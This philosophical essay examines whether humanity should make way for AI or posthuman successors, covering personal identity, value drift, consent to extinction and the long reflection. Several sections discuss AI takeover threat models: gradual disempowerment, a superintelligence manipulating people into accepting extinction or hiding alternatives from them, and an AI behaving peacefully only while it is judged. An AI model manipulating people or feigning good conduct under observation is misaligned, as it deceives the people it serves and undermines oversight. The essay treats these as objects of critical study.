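Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological. He distinguished direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an old intention, from chains of overlapping links. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of being five, but she remembers being 40, and at 40 she remembered being five. Someone who became posthuman through a hundred changes could be connected to the final posthuman by an unbroken chain but have no direct links to it. Parfit thought that both relations matter and that direct links come in degrees, so this person might reasonably care less about the final posthuman than about herself next year.

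Bostrom thinks the case that a person survives becoming posthuman is strongest when the changes add new abilities without destroying old ones, happen gradually, and are freely and competently chosen at each step. It also helps if she can still use her old abilities from time to time, keeps her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her close relationships, and can fit the change into her life story. He doesn't think all of these are necessary, since we don't demand so much of someone who emigrates or converts to a religion.

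The bioethicist Walter Glannon has argued that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable, because memories and intentions could not keep someone the same person for that long. Bostrom answers that people can have projects that last for centuries and that technology might improve their memories. He adds that Glannon's argument would also make it undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults don't remember being small and small children make no plans for their forties. We don't think growing up is a misfortune, so he asks why continuing to develop should be one.

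Comparing becoming posthuman to a toddler growing up helps Bostrom answer the claim that a great change must amount to death. But a toddler has no marriage, vocation or considered values to lose, and is surrounded by adults who can report that adulthood is bearable. The first people to become posthuman would have no one who had already made the change to tell them what it was like.

If people survive enhancement, person-affecting views give it a large advantage over replacement. Raising eight billion existing people from a welfare of 50 to 90 gives them a total benefit of 320 billion units. On these views, replacing them with eight billion artificial people at 90 benefits nobody, although the total view ranks the two outcomes equally.

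### Hanson on drifting values

Our descendants may come to hold values we would dislike even if nobody alters them on purpose. Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases conversations in which the economist Robin Hanson argues that this is normal. Attitudes to gender, family, work and religion have changed enormously. Farmers' values replaced foragers' values, and growing wealth has since let people return to some of the older ones. Hanson thinks arguments had little to do with these changes, because people mostly adapt to their circumstances.

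Hanson infers that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future, since, as Barnett also argued, strange values would be a reason to fear our biological descendants too. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he calls human-level AIs "literally our descendants", because culture now shapes human behaviour more than DNA does and we are giving AIs our laughter, love, art and law. He compares fearing them to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case people in space one day outnumber those who stay. There is no rival group in space yet, only descendants who might one day live there. He concludes that we should let our artificial descendants choose what they become.

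Two of the people Hanson debated doubted that human values had changed so deeply. In Lantz's paraphrase, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that core values such as enjoying one's experiences have changed much less than others. Hanson answers that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks an ancient Greek who had time to reflect would approve of most of our values, including our rejection of slavery. Hanson replies that the Greek might still hate things such as our neglect of his gods, our disrespect for elders and our promiscuity.

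In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants Hanson's history for the sake of argument and questions what follows from it. He argues that if our descendants' values would seem worthless to us even after full reflection, that is a reason to influence the future more rather than to relax about AI. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that almost everyone is glad to have their own values, and that even beings who wanted to create as much suffering as possible would be glad to have theirs. He thinks we should instead ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they left our values alone.

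Carlsmith also denies that shaping future values must be a kind of brainwashing. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create one person and you divert it to a button that will create another, you haven't tampered with anybody's mind. He still finds something uncomfortable about controlling what later people will care about, and he credits Hanson with noticing it. (He adds that training AIs today is less like choosing a button and raises more serious worries about brainwashing.)

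A reader commenting on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* says the fact that human values change is no argument against the values one holds now. Another reader says AI makes this change much faster. Speed also matters in the hundred-generation case, because parents can't judge each change if all hundred happen while their children are growing up.

Hanson's deeper worry is that preventing drift would require permanent control over everybody. He fears a civilisation that never leaves the solar system because it cannot trust its settlers, and he would rather have very weird descendants. That is a serious objection to locking in today's values, but we can try to pass on kindness or honesty without fixing everything else. Hanson also thinks some cultural change is unhealthy. In an interview on The Trajectory, Faggella's podcast, he warns that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that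 once made civilisations robust, and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order unless we change course radically.

### Perfecting humans instead

One could also object to the argument for artificial replacement that we could use enhancement to cure the flaws in human lives instead of dying out. Shiller answers that it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch, because evolution did not make our bodies easy to repair. Our traits come from such complicated interactions between genes and environment that removing one flaw may cause a worse problem elsewhere. He also thinks that AI is advancing much faster than our ability to cure emotional troubles.

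Shiller may be right about the difficulty of perfecting humans, but a delay matters little if we take the long view, as he does. In the earlier example, replacement gained 4,000 units of welfare for one place in the population over a hundred generations. If perfecting humans took ten generations longer, the gain would still be 3,600. Over a thousand generations, the delay would reduce the gain by only 1%.

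His other answer is that even perfect humans would use more resources than artificial people. This applies to people who keep their bodies, but not to uploads, who would need no farmland and might use no more resources than any other artificial mind. Someone could therefore accept nearly all of Shiller's premises and still reject extinction, but only if they think people survive uploading.

### Why humans might not merge with AI

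Altman has called a merger with machines our best hope, but Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that it won't happen by default. People have used tools for millennia without merging with them, he says, and implanting guns and swords in people's arms would be possible but a terrible idea. A chip that let you think "add 7 and 5" and get the answer would be little better than a calculator in your hand. To merge with an AI properly, you would have to rewire every part of your brain, and it would then be unclear in what sense the brain was still yours.

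Alexander also expects human-machine hybrids to fall behind. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander thinks there may be a similar period when cyborgs outperform AIs at other things, but it will probably end before anyone knows how to merge with machines. A few rich eccentrics might merge later and be slightly less far behind than other humans.

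The comparison with swords is the weaker part of this argument, because people do accept pacemakers and cochlear implants to restore something they have lost. The chess example is better evidence, but it's about winning. A woman might want a better memory to enjoy her life, and she needn't mind that a machine remembers more. Hybrids could be common and happy even if they weren't in charge of anything.

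Hanson describes a different route in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He expects that people will eventually be able to emulate human brains on computers, and will then copy, speed up and improve the emulations. He considers emulations far more human than other AIs and thinks they could remain more cost-effective at many important tasks for a long time. If he is right, humans could stay competitive by becoming software, without joining their brains to a machine that thinks differently. Nobody can emulate a human brain yet, and other AIs may be far ahead by the time anyone can.

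### Whether posthumans would matter more than we do

Bostrom assumes that humans and posthumans would have equal moral status and differ only in how well their lives go. Other philosophers have questioned whether their status would be equal. McMahan has pointed out that if persons matter more than animals because of their greater mental capacities, beings whose capacities exceeded ours by as much as ours exceed those of animals might matter more than we do. Agar has argued that such beings are probably possible. A mouse has a higher moral status than a rock, and a person has a higher status than a mouse, so he thinks it would be surprising if no being could have a higher status than a person.

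Allen Buchanan argues instead that personhood is a threshold. Anyone who can respond to moral reasons and hold others to account has the full status of a person, and greater intelligence doesn't raise that status. This fits how we treat one another, since we don't think a brilliant physicist has a stronger right to life than a bus driver. Buchanan's opponents can reply that the physicist and the driver differ far less from each other than either would from a posthuman. But they can't easily say what new capacity would give posthumans a higher status, and if that capacity is beyond our understanding, we have little reason to believe in it.

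Some apparent differences in status are really differences in what someone stands to lose. If a posthuman has 800 good years ahead and a human has 40, the posthuman would lose twenty times as many by dying. That might justify saving the posthuman first when a rescuer can save only one. It wouldn't justify using the human as a means, just as having more years left doesn't entitle a woman of 20 to conduct dangerous experiments on a man of 90.

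Agar fears that posthumans would do that. According to Bronstein, he thinks people with vastly longer lives to lose would have good reasons to test medicines on unmodified humans, and that the two groups might be too different for moral reciprocity, as humans and chimpanzees are. The sociologist James Hughes hopes that humans, chimpanzees and posthumans will have common rights because they are all persons. Agar asks how this change would happen when we still deny chimpanzees such protection. His doubt about how posthumans would behave is reasonable, but it doesn't change their obligations. If Buchanan is right, they would owe us everything persons owe one another, however stupid we seemed to them.

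If he's wrong, posthumans might owe us less, and Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create beings who could be entitled to sacrifice us. His conclusion doesn't depend on posthumans being wicked. Even if their interests counted for more than ours, we could refuse to put our children at risk of being sacrificed.

Unequal access to enhancement makes the danger of mistreatment more pressing. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* describes the transhumanist view that enhancement should be widely available and that individuals should have broad freedom to choose it. Bronstein objects that the world's poor, who can't obtain treatment for malaria, would not get this choice. If only some people became posthuman, the risk of mistreatment would last as long as anyone remained unenhanced, whereas if humans gently died out beside artificial successors, it would end with the last human.

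## Consent, and extinction against human will

Someone could wrong humans without conquering them, even if they die out gently alongside artificial successors. Suppose a government that agrees with Shiller secretly makes everyone infertile by adding a drug to the water. People live long, comfortable lives, and the machines that succeed them are excellent. Nobody dies early, but the succession is not voluntary because people never agreed to it.

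Four features help distinguish a takeover from a voluntary succession. The first is killing, even if the victims feel nothing. The second is violating other rights, for example by interfering with people's bodies, taking their property or deceiving them about something important. The third is that people have no choice, because refusing is impossible or ruinous. The fourth is that the change is irreversible. The drug in the water kills nobody but has the other three features.

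Even a voluntary succession is irreversible once no human can have children, so irreversibility alone doesn't distinguish it from a forced one. But people who agree to something permanent by mistake can't correct the mistake, so their agreement needs to be especially well informed.

### What Shiller and Benatar rule out

Shiller says that his argument doesn't justify extinction by force, but he doesn't say that force would be wrong however great the benefit, and nothing in his premises implies that it would be. His proviso also mentions only people who exist now, although the gradual extinction he imagines would involve many later generations.

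He also allows that people may have a right to natural children, and this freedom makes extinction unlikely. Suppose 99% of people choose artificial children and the other 1%, 80 million people, have three human children per couple. If their descendants do the same and have enough room, there will be more than eight billion humans again after 12 generations. So humanity probably can't guarantee its own extinction while respecting everyone's reproductive freedom.

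In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar hopes that humanity will end through childlessness. According to Torres, Benatar calls this a dying-extinction and contrasts it with a killing-extinction, which is roughly involuntary extinction. The Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmental group, is one of the few pro-extinctionist groups that accept killing. It wants a few people to wipe out everyone else.

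But extinction can be forced on people without killing anyone, as with the drug in the water. It can also involve deaths that people choose. The nineteenth-century pessimist Philipp Mainländer accepted suicide as well as childlessness, so his route to extinction would include such deaths. We therefore can't tell whether people consented to extinction just by checking whether anyone dies early.

### Finneron-Burns's contractualist test

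Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, applies the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism to extinction. The agreement in this theory is hypothetical, so the test is what people could reasonably reject, not what they have actually agreed to.

Only personal reasons count directly, meaning those about how a principle affects someone's well-being, rights or treatment. An impersonal reason, such as the total happiness in the world, counts only if it affects someone's life. *Extinction* (2023), a blog post that reproduces the opening of a later paper by Finneron-Burns, gives the example of animal pain. If animals are not persons, their pain is not in itself a personal reason to reject a principle. But a woman who cares deeply about animals could object to a principle that prevented her from living by that concern.

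Finneron-Burns considers four reasons against extinction. It would prevent billions of happy lives, it would end intelligent life and civilisation, it could cause people pain and early death, and it could drive them to despair. She counts only the pain, the deaths and the despair, because these happen to people who exist, and she thinks nobody owes a justification to people who never exist. She concludes that extinction is not wrong if humans bring it about "voluntarily and unanimously" and infringe no other rights, although she struggles to imagine a real policy that would qualify.

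Finneron-Burns argues that secretly and painlessly sterilising people with a drug in the water would show them disrespect even if they never found out. Only very strong reasons could outweigh the victims' objections.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the assumption that merely possible people have no claims on us. If they are right, unborn humans might have a complaint even against a unanimous decision to die out, but unborn machines might also have one against our decision to carry on. In the example used to test Shiller's argument, there would be 50 billion machines and 10 billion humans, so giving possible people claims doesn't obviously strengthen the case for human survival.

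### Whose agreement would count

Unanimity among eight billion people is almost impossible. If each person independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about one in 3,000. There are also roughly two billion people under 15, whose parents would have to consent for them. Parents may consent to an operation that benefits their child, but giving up the child's future chance to have a family hardly benefits the child.

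Every living human could agree to extinction as an adult no sooner than 18 years after the last birth. The youngest women could then still have children for about 25 years, so humanity could make the decision before it became irreversible. But this would be possible only if people had already voluntarily stopped having children.

A majority vote is more practical, but if 51% of eight billion people vote for extinction, nearly four billion are overruled. Voters who lose an ordinary election can try again at the next one, whereas a woman who is 40 when a majority bans having children will probably never have another chance to have a baby. A vote could reasonably settle how much public money to spend on building artificial people, but it is much harder to justify using one to decide whether she may have a child.

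Finneron-Burns does think a limit of one child per couple could be acceptable if the alternative were a future so crowded that people's lives were barely worth living. In her example, a childless couple and a couple with one child both need the same drug to conceive, but there is only one dose. Most people would give it to the childless couple, which suggests that being denied a first child is a much greater burden than being denied a second.

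A permanent one-child rule would nevertheless end humanity. If the population halved every generation, eight billion people would dwindle to none in about 33 generations. Whether the rule passes Finneron-Burns's test depends on its purpose. It can pass if it prevents overcrowding, because it then protects people who will actually exist and would otherwise live in poverty. It fails if it is meant to make room for artificial people, because they are only possible people, and on her view their missed happiness can't justify the burden.

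If artificial people already exist and are persons, it would be hard to deny them a vote, but 50 billion of them could outvote 10 billion humans by five to one. Being outvoted would be alarming if a vote could take away a person's life or children. Humans would have much less to fear from being in the minority if everyone had rights that no vote could remove.

Children born after an agreement have not agreed to it. Finneron-Burns thinks we owe future people who will actually exist the same justification as people alive today, so their parents' consent is not enough. These children may also decide to have larger families than planned. If humanity planned to halve itself every generation and each generation had a 90% chance of keeping to the plan, the chance that all 33 generations would do so would be about 3%.

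According to Torres, Benatar proposes a "phased extinction" in which people might be justified in creating some children because the final generation's lives would otherwise be so miserable. But on Benatar's own view, existence harms these children too, and they can't consent beforehand to bear that harm for other people's sake.

People who refuse also need resources, not just permission to have children. Philosophers often treat reproductive autonomy as a negative right, meaning that others must not interfere but don't have to help. Successors who owned all the farmland could respect that right while human families starved. In the earlier example, one per cent of the resources would support 100 million humans, which would be enough for the 80 million who refused, but they would need secure control of that share.

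### Private choices and a collective decision

A couple who don't want children need nobody's permission. If every couple makes the same choice, humanity ends even though nobody decided to end it. Each couple may have assumed that others would have children. They chose not to have children but didn't consent to extinction, and some might have chosen differently if they had known what everyone else was doing. This would be a failure of coordination, not a takeover, and publishing the number of births would help prevent it.

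A collective decision differs from private choices not to have children because it claims authority over people who disagree. A couple who choose not to have children leave their neighbors free to have them, but a parliament that bans having children does not. So millions of private choices can be innocent even though a law with the same result would not be.

It also suggests that Finneron-Burns's unanimity condition is stronger than her test requires. If all but 8,000 people freely remained childless, and those 8,000 were so scattered that their grandchildren couldn't find partners, humanity would die out without unanimous agreement. The grandchildren would have a real complaint, because they would be lonely and unable to have families. But preventing this would have required making other people have children they didn't want, which is a heavier burden. A principle that allows people to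 remain childless could therefore survive the test.

The same freedom also limits what people who want humanity to continue may do. Someone who agrees with Sidgwick that a universal refusal to have children would be a terrible crime may plead with people or pay them to become parents, but may not force women to become pregnant, because that would violate the same right as forcing them to be sterilised.

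### A superintelligence that argues for extinction

Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to accept Benatar's case against having children. It kills no one and uses no physical force, but whether people really consented depends on how it changed their minds.

One way to find out is to ask whether they would still agree if they knew exactly how the machine had persuaded them. Someone who had studied Benatar's argument and checked each step probably would. A woman whose baby had died might not, if she learned that the machine had picked the moment of her deepest grief to tell her that life was mostly suffering.

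We could also ask whether the machine could have persuaded people of the opposite. If it could persuade 99% of people to give up having children, and could just as easily have persuaded 99% to want five each, their agreement is no evidence that the argument is good.

If the machine used Benatar's argument to stop humans from having children while making billions of copies of itself that could feel pain, its conduct would contradict that argument.

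Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that respects our values and that we recognise as a better moral reasoner than we are. It discovers that conscious creatures suffer much more than they realise and that preventing suffering matters more to us than adding happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is best for all future conscious beings on Earth. Metzinger stresses that this is a thought experiment, not a prediction.

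His machine also believes that humans can't accept its conclusion because of what he calls "existence bias". Evolution has made us willing to do almost anything to go on existing, even when this is irrational. He asks how we would argue against such a machine if it gently showed us its research, and he predicts that humanity would declare war on it.

The idea of existence bias is dangerous if the machine uses it to dismiss every refusal. People may refuse extinction because evolution made them love life, but a surgeon has to accept a competent patient's refusal of an operation even if she refuses because she is afraid of knives. Metzinger says that anti-natalists generally wouldn't violate the rights of people who already exist. Gloor's *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* describes the machine as built to assist us with ethical deliberation. Such an assistant should present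 its case and leave the decision to us.

People who deferred to the machine would also be giving weak consent. We trust doctors whose reasoning we can't follow, but we can ask for a second opinion and see how earlier patients fared. With extinction, there would be no earlier case of a species like ours to check.

Informed consent also requires knowing the alternatives. Metzinger suggests that meditation, drugs or changes to our brains might make our lives worth living, although wild animals would still suffer. If a machine knew how to do this but offered us only extinction, it would be hiding an option we would want to know about. His scenario also may not lead to succession, because he thinks a fully rational superintelligence would have no difficulty ending its own existence too.

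### Economic pressure that nobody chose

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and his colleagues, describes how humans could lose control without any attack or deception. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, companies that keep human workers lose business to companies that don't. Governments that get most of their revenue from AI have less reason to listen to their citizens. In the worst case, humans could no longer get what they need to survive.

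Suppose a couple want two children but can't afford a home because data centres have outbid families for land and electricity. Nobody has forbidden them to have children. Many couples today also have fewer children than they want because housing is expensive, and people don't call that a takeover.

Today's couple can vote, strike or campaign for cheaper housing, but none of this would work if humans had lost their influence over companies and governments. So the future couple may have as much formal freedom as couples do now, but humanity as a whole could no longer change the conditions in which they choose.

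People can agree to each step of gradual disempowerment without agreeing to the result. If each of a thousand villagers agrees to take one bucket from a pond, it doesn't follow that they agreed to drain it, and the same reasoning applies if a defender cites the cheap goods people bought and the contracts they signed as consent. Gradual disempowerment therefore differs from voluntary succession, which requires people to freely accept the result, and from a takeover in the usual sense, which someone imposes by force or deception.

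### Developers who don't ask

A small group of developers might build successors without consulting anyone else. Inventors don't usually ask for permission, and it would have been absurd to hold a referendum on the printing press. Nor would everyone need to consent to successors that harmed nobody, such as machines that settled a distant galaxy.

Consent matters when successors would displace or endanger other people. If a project has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, its expected death toll is 800 million. Even if the developers sincerely and correctly believe that the outcome will be good, they may still wrong the people they put at risk, just as a surgeon wrongs a sleeping stranger by operating without permission, even if the operation cures him.

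It is less clear whom the developers should ask. Customers can consent only for themselves. An elected American government would represent about 4% of the world's population, while the risk would fall on everyone.

| Case | Does it kill people? | Does it violate other rights? | Do people lack a choice? | Is it irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone freely stays childless | No | No | No | Only once nobody can have children |
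| A majority bans children | No | Yes | Yes, for the minority | Only once nobody can have children |
| Secret sterilisation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a cure exists |
| A machine persuades everyone honestly | No | No | No | Only once nobody can have children |
| A machine tricks everyone | No | Yes | Yes | Only once nobody can have children |
| Economic pressure squeezes humans out | Perhaps, through poverty | Not necessarily | Yes, for humanity as a whole | Probably |
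| Developers build dangerous successors without asking | Perhaps | Yes, by imposing the risk | Yes, for everyone else | Probably |
| Successors attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nobody survives |

### If consent matters only for its effects

Some utilitarians would say that consent matters only because of its consequences. People usually know what is good for them, and those who have agreed to a change are less likely to be frightened or to fight it. These are good practical reasons for asking, but if they are the only ones, a large enough benefit can outweigh a refusal.

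This gives little protection in the earlier example, where artificial people produce 4,000 billion more units of welfare per generation than humans would with the same resources. A whole human life contains 50 units, so killing eight billion people removes at most 400 billion. On the total view, killing everyone is therefore better than delaying replacement by more than a tenth of a generation, or about three years.

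A defender of the total view can reply that these numbers leave out a great deal. A war might destroy the successors, we might doubt that they are conscious, and a civilisation that began with mass murder might stay violent. These are strong reasons against a takeover in practice, but they weaken as the successors become more powerful and we become more confident that they are conscious.

Torres considers a superintelligence that kills everyone instantly, without warning or pain. Followers of Epicurus, who held that death can't harm the person who dies, may think this isn't bad for the victims. Most people think it would still be a terrible loss for those killed, because it would deprive them of the years they had left. The total view counts that loss, but allows the successors' happiness to make up for it.

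Defenders of rights deny that successors' greater value could justify killing humans against their will. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients, even though five lives are worth more than one. In contractualist terms, everyone could reasonably reject a principle that let others kill them whenever somebody happier could use their resources, because nobody living under it could count on being alive next year.

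The successors would have reason to reject that principle too. If beings at 90 may kill beings at 50 to take their place, beings at 95 may later kill the beings at 90. An artificial person who wanted a secure life would therefore have a reason to respect our lives.

Rights are hardest to defend when the numbers are very large. Many people who believe in rights would allow killing one innocent person to save a million. If 10<sup>18</sup> digital lives depend on our extinction, it might seem fanatical to reject extinction because it would violate the rights of eight billion people.

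Saving a million people prevents deaths, whereas replacing humanity with digital people would create new lives, and nobody dies if those lives are never created. Even if possible people have some claim to be created, that doesn't entail a claim to have others killed for them. A drowning man has a claim to be rescued, but that doesn't justify throwing another passenger out of the lifeboat to make room for him.

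Anyone who accepts this defence must also accept that humans may refuse to make way for a future that would be far better overall. This concession is smaller than it looks, because people who refuse have no general right to stop others from building harmless successors elsewhere. They can insist on keeping their own lives, families and fair share of resources without claiming everything else.

### Whether force shows that a successor is unworthy

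Scott Alexander suggests another reason to care about how successors gain power, writing in Astral Codex Ten that aliens who want to kill humanity are "not as superior to us as they think". He would likewise be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it didn't want to replace us by force.

Alexander's claim is plausible if superiority includes moral superiority. Being good partly means respecting other people's lives, so a being that kills for land lacks something important, however clever it is. But his claim has to be about aggression rather than all force, because he thinks we may use a clever trick to destroy the alien fleet. Conscious machines also wouldn't show themselves unworthy by fighting to escape slavery.

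Aggression can also be evidence about what successors would do next. Suppose we think a new kind of AI is equally likely to be good or bad, and that good AIs would attack humanity 5% of the time, perhaps through a misunderstanding, while bad ones would attack 60% of the time. If the AI attacks, the chance that it is good falls from 50% to about 8%. If it doesn't attack, the chance rises only to about 70%. Peaceful behaviour would be even weaker evidence if the AI knew that we were judging it, or if it could get everything it wanted by waiting.

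One objection is that if willingness to take land by force makes a civilisation unworthy of the future, humanity seems unworthy too. People have conquered one another throughout history, and Alexander compares the aliens to English colonists in America.

Alexander could reply that the colonists weren't as superior as they thought either. Their conduct counted against any claim they had to replace the people already there, but they and their children still had the right to live. In the same way, humans don't need to have behaved perfectly to object when somebody tries to kill them. The victims of conquest were human too, and it would be perverse to use their conquest as a reason to conquer their descendants.

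The objection does show that a violent beginning need not make everything that follows worthless. Some descendants of conquerors have built fairer societies and condemned what their ancestors did, and a machine civilisation founded on our murder might improve in the same way. But human conquerors die and leave power to descendants who can repudiate them. If the machines never aged, the original killers could stay in power for as long as the civilisation lasted.

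## Reflecting for a long time before choosing

Even if everyone alive freely agreed to make way for machines, the choice could be a terrible mistake. Aristotle thought hard about how people should live, and he still defended slavery. The philosopher William MacAskill infers that we probably hold some beliefs that later generations will find just as appalling. In two interviews in 2018, he proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would spend a very long time working out what is valuable before doing anything it can't undo.

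In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes a three-stage plan for humanity. Humanity would first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then undertake the long reflection, and finally set about achieving its potential, for example by settling other star systems. Ord suggests reflecting for centuries or more. According to EA Forum's *Long reflection*, other writers have proposed tens of thousands of years or longer, and MacAskill has mentioned perhaps a million.

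These periods are short compared with how long humanity could last. If our descendants survive for a billion years, reflecting for ten thousand years would be like spending seven hours of an eighty-year life on the question, and reflecting for a million years would be like spending a month. MacAskill compares the long reflection to the time a young person spends thinking before committing to a career.

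*For A Deep Reflection*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, points out that Ord doesn't expect progress to stop while people reflect. MacAskill would have people solve problems such as poverty during this period, and do things that look good on almost any moral view, such as learning more about the world and becoming more empathetic. They would put off only the choices that might permanently set humanity's course.

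Succession is one of the choices that Ord's argument for long reflection covers. His examples include genetically improving our biology and letting people adopt many new biological forms. Humanity can wait a thousand years and still make way for machines, but if it dies out, no human can reconsider. The choice may become irreversible well before the last human dies. Once 50 billion conscious machines exist, it would be wrong to switch them off just because they have disappointed us, and if they run everything, we may not be able to stop them.

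### What it is worth to wait

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until we know more. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the successors are good. Succession is worth 100 if they are good and −100 if they are bad, and staying human is worth 10. If we have to choose today, succession has an expected value of 40 (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100), so it beats staying human.

Now suppose reflection would let us know for certain which kind of successors we would get. We would choose succession in the 70% of cases where the successors are good and stay human in the rest, for an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10, or 73. Reflection adds 33, all of it from avoiding bad successors.

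Real reflection could reach the wrong verdict. Let *q* be the chance that its verdict is right, whichever kind of successors we would get. If we always follow the verdict, the expected value is 0.7 × [100*q* + 10(1 − *q*)] + 0.3 × [10*q* − 100(1 − *q*)], or 96*q* − 23. This exceeds 40, the expected value of acting at once, only if *q* is greater than 63/96, or about 66%. If the verdict is right 60% of the time, the expected value is 34.6, so acting at once would be better.

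But we don't have to follow the verdict. At 60% accuracy, a verdict against succession lowers the chance that the successors are good from 70% to only 61%. Succession is still worth about 22, so we should go ahead. If reflecting does no harm in itself and we know how reliable it is, we can't expect to lose by it. Below 66% accuracy, its verdict should never change our decision.

How much we gain depends on how sure we were to begin with.

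| Chance that the successors are good | Best choice today | Its value | Value with perfect reflection | Accuracy needed to change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stay human | 10 | 55 | 55% |
| 70% | Succession | 40 | 73 | 66% |
| 90% | Succession | 80 | 91 | 88% |
| 99% | Succession | 98 | 99.1 | 99% |

A successionist who is 99% sure therefore has almost no reason to wait, so it matters whether that confidence is justified. If people who say they are 99% sure about moral questions are right 70% of the time, they should use the 70% row. Aristotle's example suggests that very clever people can be badly overconfident.

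### What waiting costs

If the delay itself reduces value by 10 units, perhaps because good successors miss centuries of happiness, the verdict has to be right more than 76% of the time for waiting to be better than acting now. MacAskill thinks the loss from delay is small because so much time remains, and he is surely right if the future lasts a billion years.

The risk of extinction is a much bigger drawback of waiting. Suppose that reflection eventually gives a perfect answer, but humanity may die out first, an outcome with a value of 0, and that acting now would remove this danger. Waiting is then better only if the chance of surviving until the answer arrives is greater than 40/73, or about 55%. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If every century were that dangerous, humanity would have a 58% chance of surviving three centuries and a 48% chance of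 surviving four, so waiting much longer than three centuries would be worse than acting now, even for a perfect answer. For a reflection of ten thousand years to be better than acting now, the risk would have to be below about 0.6% a century, and for a million years, below 0.006%. This is a good reason to achieve existential security before the long reflection, as Ord proposes.

Option value is also why Paul Christiano prefers an aligned AI even to a successor that is probably good. He guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover 25% of the value we would lose by building them. He added that more thought could move this figure to zero or to over 90%. Such an uncertain estimate is a strong reason to think more before handing over the world.

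His preference depends, however, on how likely alignment is to succeed. If an aligned AI would secure the 73 units but a failed attempt to build one would leave nothing, the attempt is better than a successor worth 40 units only if its chance of success is above about 55%. Christiano accepts this sort of reasoning, since he considers a good unaligned successor a plausible "Plan B" if alignment proves very difficult.

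Lukas Gloor, who replied to Metzinger's thought experiment, doubts arguments from option value more generally, because they rely on careful, compassionate people being in charge when the time comes to choose, and a future with such people in charge is already the one we had least reason to fear. Suppose that, while most of humanity reflects, there is a 50% chance that a reckless group imposes its own successors, who have only a 30% chance of being good. That outcome is worth −40, so the plan to wait is worth 0.5 × 73 − 0.5 × 40, or 16.5, and choosing carefully today would have been better. The value of waiting therefore depends on our ability to stop other people from deciding first, though Gloor grants that option value counts for something.

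### Hanson on the power to forbid change

Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in 2021. He argues that irreversible change is ordinary, because many small choices push in the same direction and within a few decades add up to something impractical to reverse. To prevent this for centuries, somebody would have to watch and control nearly everything people do, which takes far more power than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Ord hopes existential security needs only a minimum of binding international rules, but Hanson thinks the long reflection would need an actual world government.

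Hanson would be right about a plan to stop all irreversible change, but a ban on replacing humanity could be much narrower. To stop people from building machines that could take over, somebody would have to keep track of very large computers, but nobody would need to control how people dress, worship or raise their children.

The narrower ban lets culture drift, and Hanson gives reasons to expect it to drift a long way. After ten thousand years, or about 400 generations, the people making the decision might care about things that mean nothing to us. MacAskill hopes that values will change because people find mistakes in our thinking. If they change through fashion and circumstance instead, our descendants will be no better placed to judge than we are, and we will have given up our own say without getting a better decision.

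Hanson also worries that people who grow up during the pause, in a world devoted to discussing values, may come to think that such a world is ideal. If ending the pause requires near-unanimity, a small group could keep it going forever. For example, if 200 countries each had a veto and each had an independent 5% chance of using it, a proposal to end the pause would pass about once in 28,500 attempts.

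A supporter could answer that humans lived through long periods with little technological change and often liked things as they were, so a fairly static world isn't a disaster in itself. People who think that wonderful successors could exist would still see it as one. Hanson has said he would prefer a future run by unconstrained brain emulations to an eternal reflection. Letting a simple majority vote to end the pause would make it easier to end, but nobody alive today can guarantee that people will keep that rule for ten thousand years.

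### Stocker on getting there and getting out

*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker) argues that humanity may be unable to make itself safe without first deciding the questions it wants to postpone. To remove the danger of nuclear war, for example, we might need a world government or a single country with all the weapons, and either could be permanent. If we enhance our minds to reflect better, we have already begun to turn ourselves into posthumans.

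The objection shows that we can't keep every option open, but some decisions close off far more than others. People have dissolved empires and withdrawn from treaties, but nobody has brought back an extinct human species. A world authority that stops anyone from replacing humanity would restrict our descendants, but they would still exist and could overthrow it.

Stocker also doubts that people would accept the wait. Over ten thousand years, hundreds of generations would have to give things up for strangers further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. He quotes the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether we want to condemn living people to hold up a floor "for others some day to dance on".

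The burden of waiting depends on what people have to postpone. Most people would not find it a sacrifice to go on living and having children, so they could easily accept a delay in replacing humanity with machines. A ban on enhancement would be much harder to bear. A woman of 80 who could live to 300 is unlikely to wait willingly while philosophers discuss whether long lives are good for the species. For the reflection to last, it will probably have to allow people to extend their lives, and perhaps to improve their memories, while forbidding changes that would leave no ordinary humans.

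Competition could also cut the reflection short. If the first group to reach the stars can claim most of them, each group has a reason to leave before the reflection ends, especially if it expects others to leave. Stocker concludes that once everyone knows this, the chance of finishing the reflection is zero. That goes too far, because penalties can change people's incentives. He could answer that only an authoritarian government could impose large enough penalties. Competition is a serious worry for space settlement, where the first group would gain enormously, but a group gains much less by being the first to replace itself with machines.

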